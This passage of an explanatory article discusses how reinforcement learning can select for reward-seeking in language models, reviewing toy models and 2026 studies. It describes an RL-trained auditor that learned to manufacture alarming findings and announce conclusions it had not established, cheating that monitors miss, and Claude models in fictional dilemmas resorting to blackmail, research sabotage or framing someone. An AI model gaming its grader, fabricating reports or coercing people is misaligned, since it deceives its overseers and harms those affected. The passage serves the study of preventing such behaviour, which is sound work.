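The general strategy never catches up with the local skills when there is only one environment, but with four it overtakes them because it gets four times as much practice, even though it is no more effective than they are. It would need about seven environments to overtake them if local skills grew by 20% a round instead of the assumed 10%. The calculation also assumes that practice at the general strategy transfers perfectly between environments and that practice at a local skill does not transfer at all.

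*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly found that reward-seeking can dominate even from a very low starting probability if training is varied enough. Commenters objected that generality does not single out reward-seeking, since arithmetic is also useful in many environments. Variety should favor whatever transfers, including careful reasoning and honest work, so the prediction needs the further assumption that reward-seeking transfers better than those alternatives or is easier to learn.

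Apollo Research reports that experiments on several reinforcement-learning pipelines support the framework. Højmark and colleagues did not vary the mix of environments, so their results are consistent with the prediction about variety but do not test it. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with the same amount of compute, some on a few environments and others on many, and compare their grader gaps.

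### High scores without aiming at the score

Selection can make a model better at gaming its score without making it aim at that score. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which scored well in training, but it was pursuing neither the coin nor the reward.

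A model that acts on beliefs about its grader may seek approval for its own sake, or so that training leaves some other aim intact. The grader gap does not distinguish these cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

The model's dispositions before reinforcement learning also matter. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which training amplifies tendencies that are already common. In the calculation above, a general strategy that started a millionth as common as the local skills would still be far less common than them after 100 rounds in ten environments.

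### Changing what selection favors

A searcher can improve the evaluator so that candidates gain less from being good at gaming it. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training a small Claude model as an auditor that investigates other models for hidden bad behavior. The researchers first rewarded each investigation separately, either for how alarming its findings were or for finding a behavior they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to announce conclusions it had not established.

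They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and they added some models with nothing to find. Comparison was harder to game, and including the models with nothing to find was necessary to keep false alarms rare. Under this new reward, the same investigator model learned to investigate instead of raising alarms. Its audit quality rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, while its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6.

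Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects is less reliable, because undetected cheating then scores higher than detected cheating. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitors missed, but the experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

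A developer can instead change the model's dispositions, by training it on the reasons for good conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could serve its assigned goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of text and measured how often it did so:

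| Training text | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples that showed only the right action helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. The advice matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the text and without putting the AI in a dilemma. The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. Misconduct was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended character.

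The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit than models trained on the test-like dilemmas. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations, so its test score had improved more than its conduct. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories of AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

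Variety also helped in Kutasov and colleagues' safety training, where the model improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas when they added descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions. This supports the objection that varied training can spread good conduct as well as reward-seeking.

Reinforcement learning can also reward good traits directly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved behavior on other tests. They succeeded with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with others, perhaps because their training data was not good enough for newer models.

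Training on reasons changes where selection starts but not what the score rewards. In the calculation with ten environments, the general strategy overtakes the local skills after about 80 rounds if it starts a thousandth as common, and after about 160 if it starts a millionth as common. Making a disposition a thousand times rarer here delays it by about 80 rounds if every round still rewards it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning they used rewarded harmless behavior. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.
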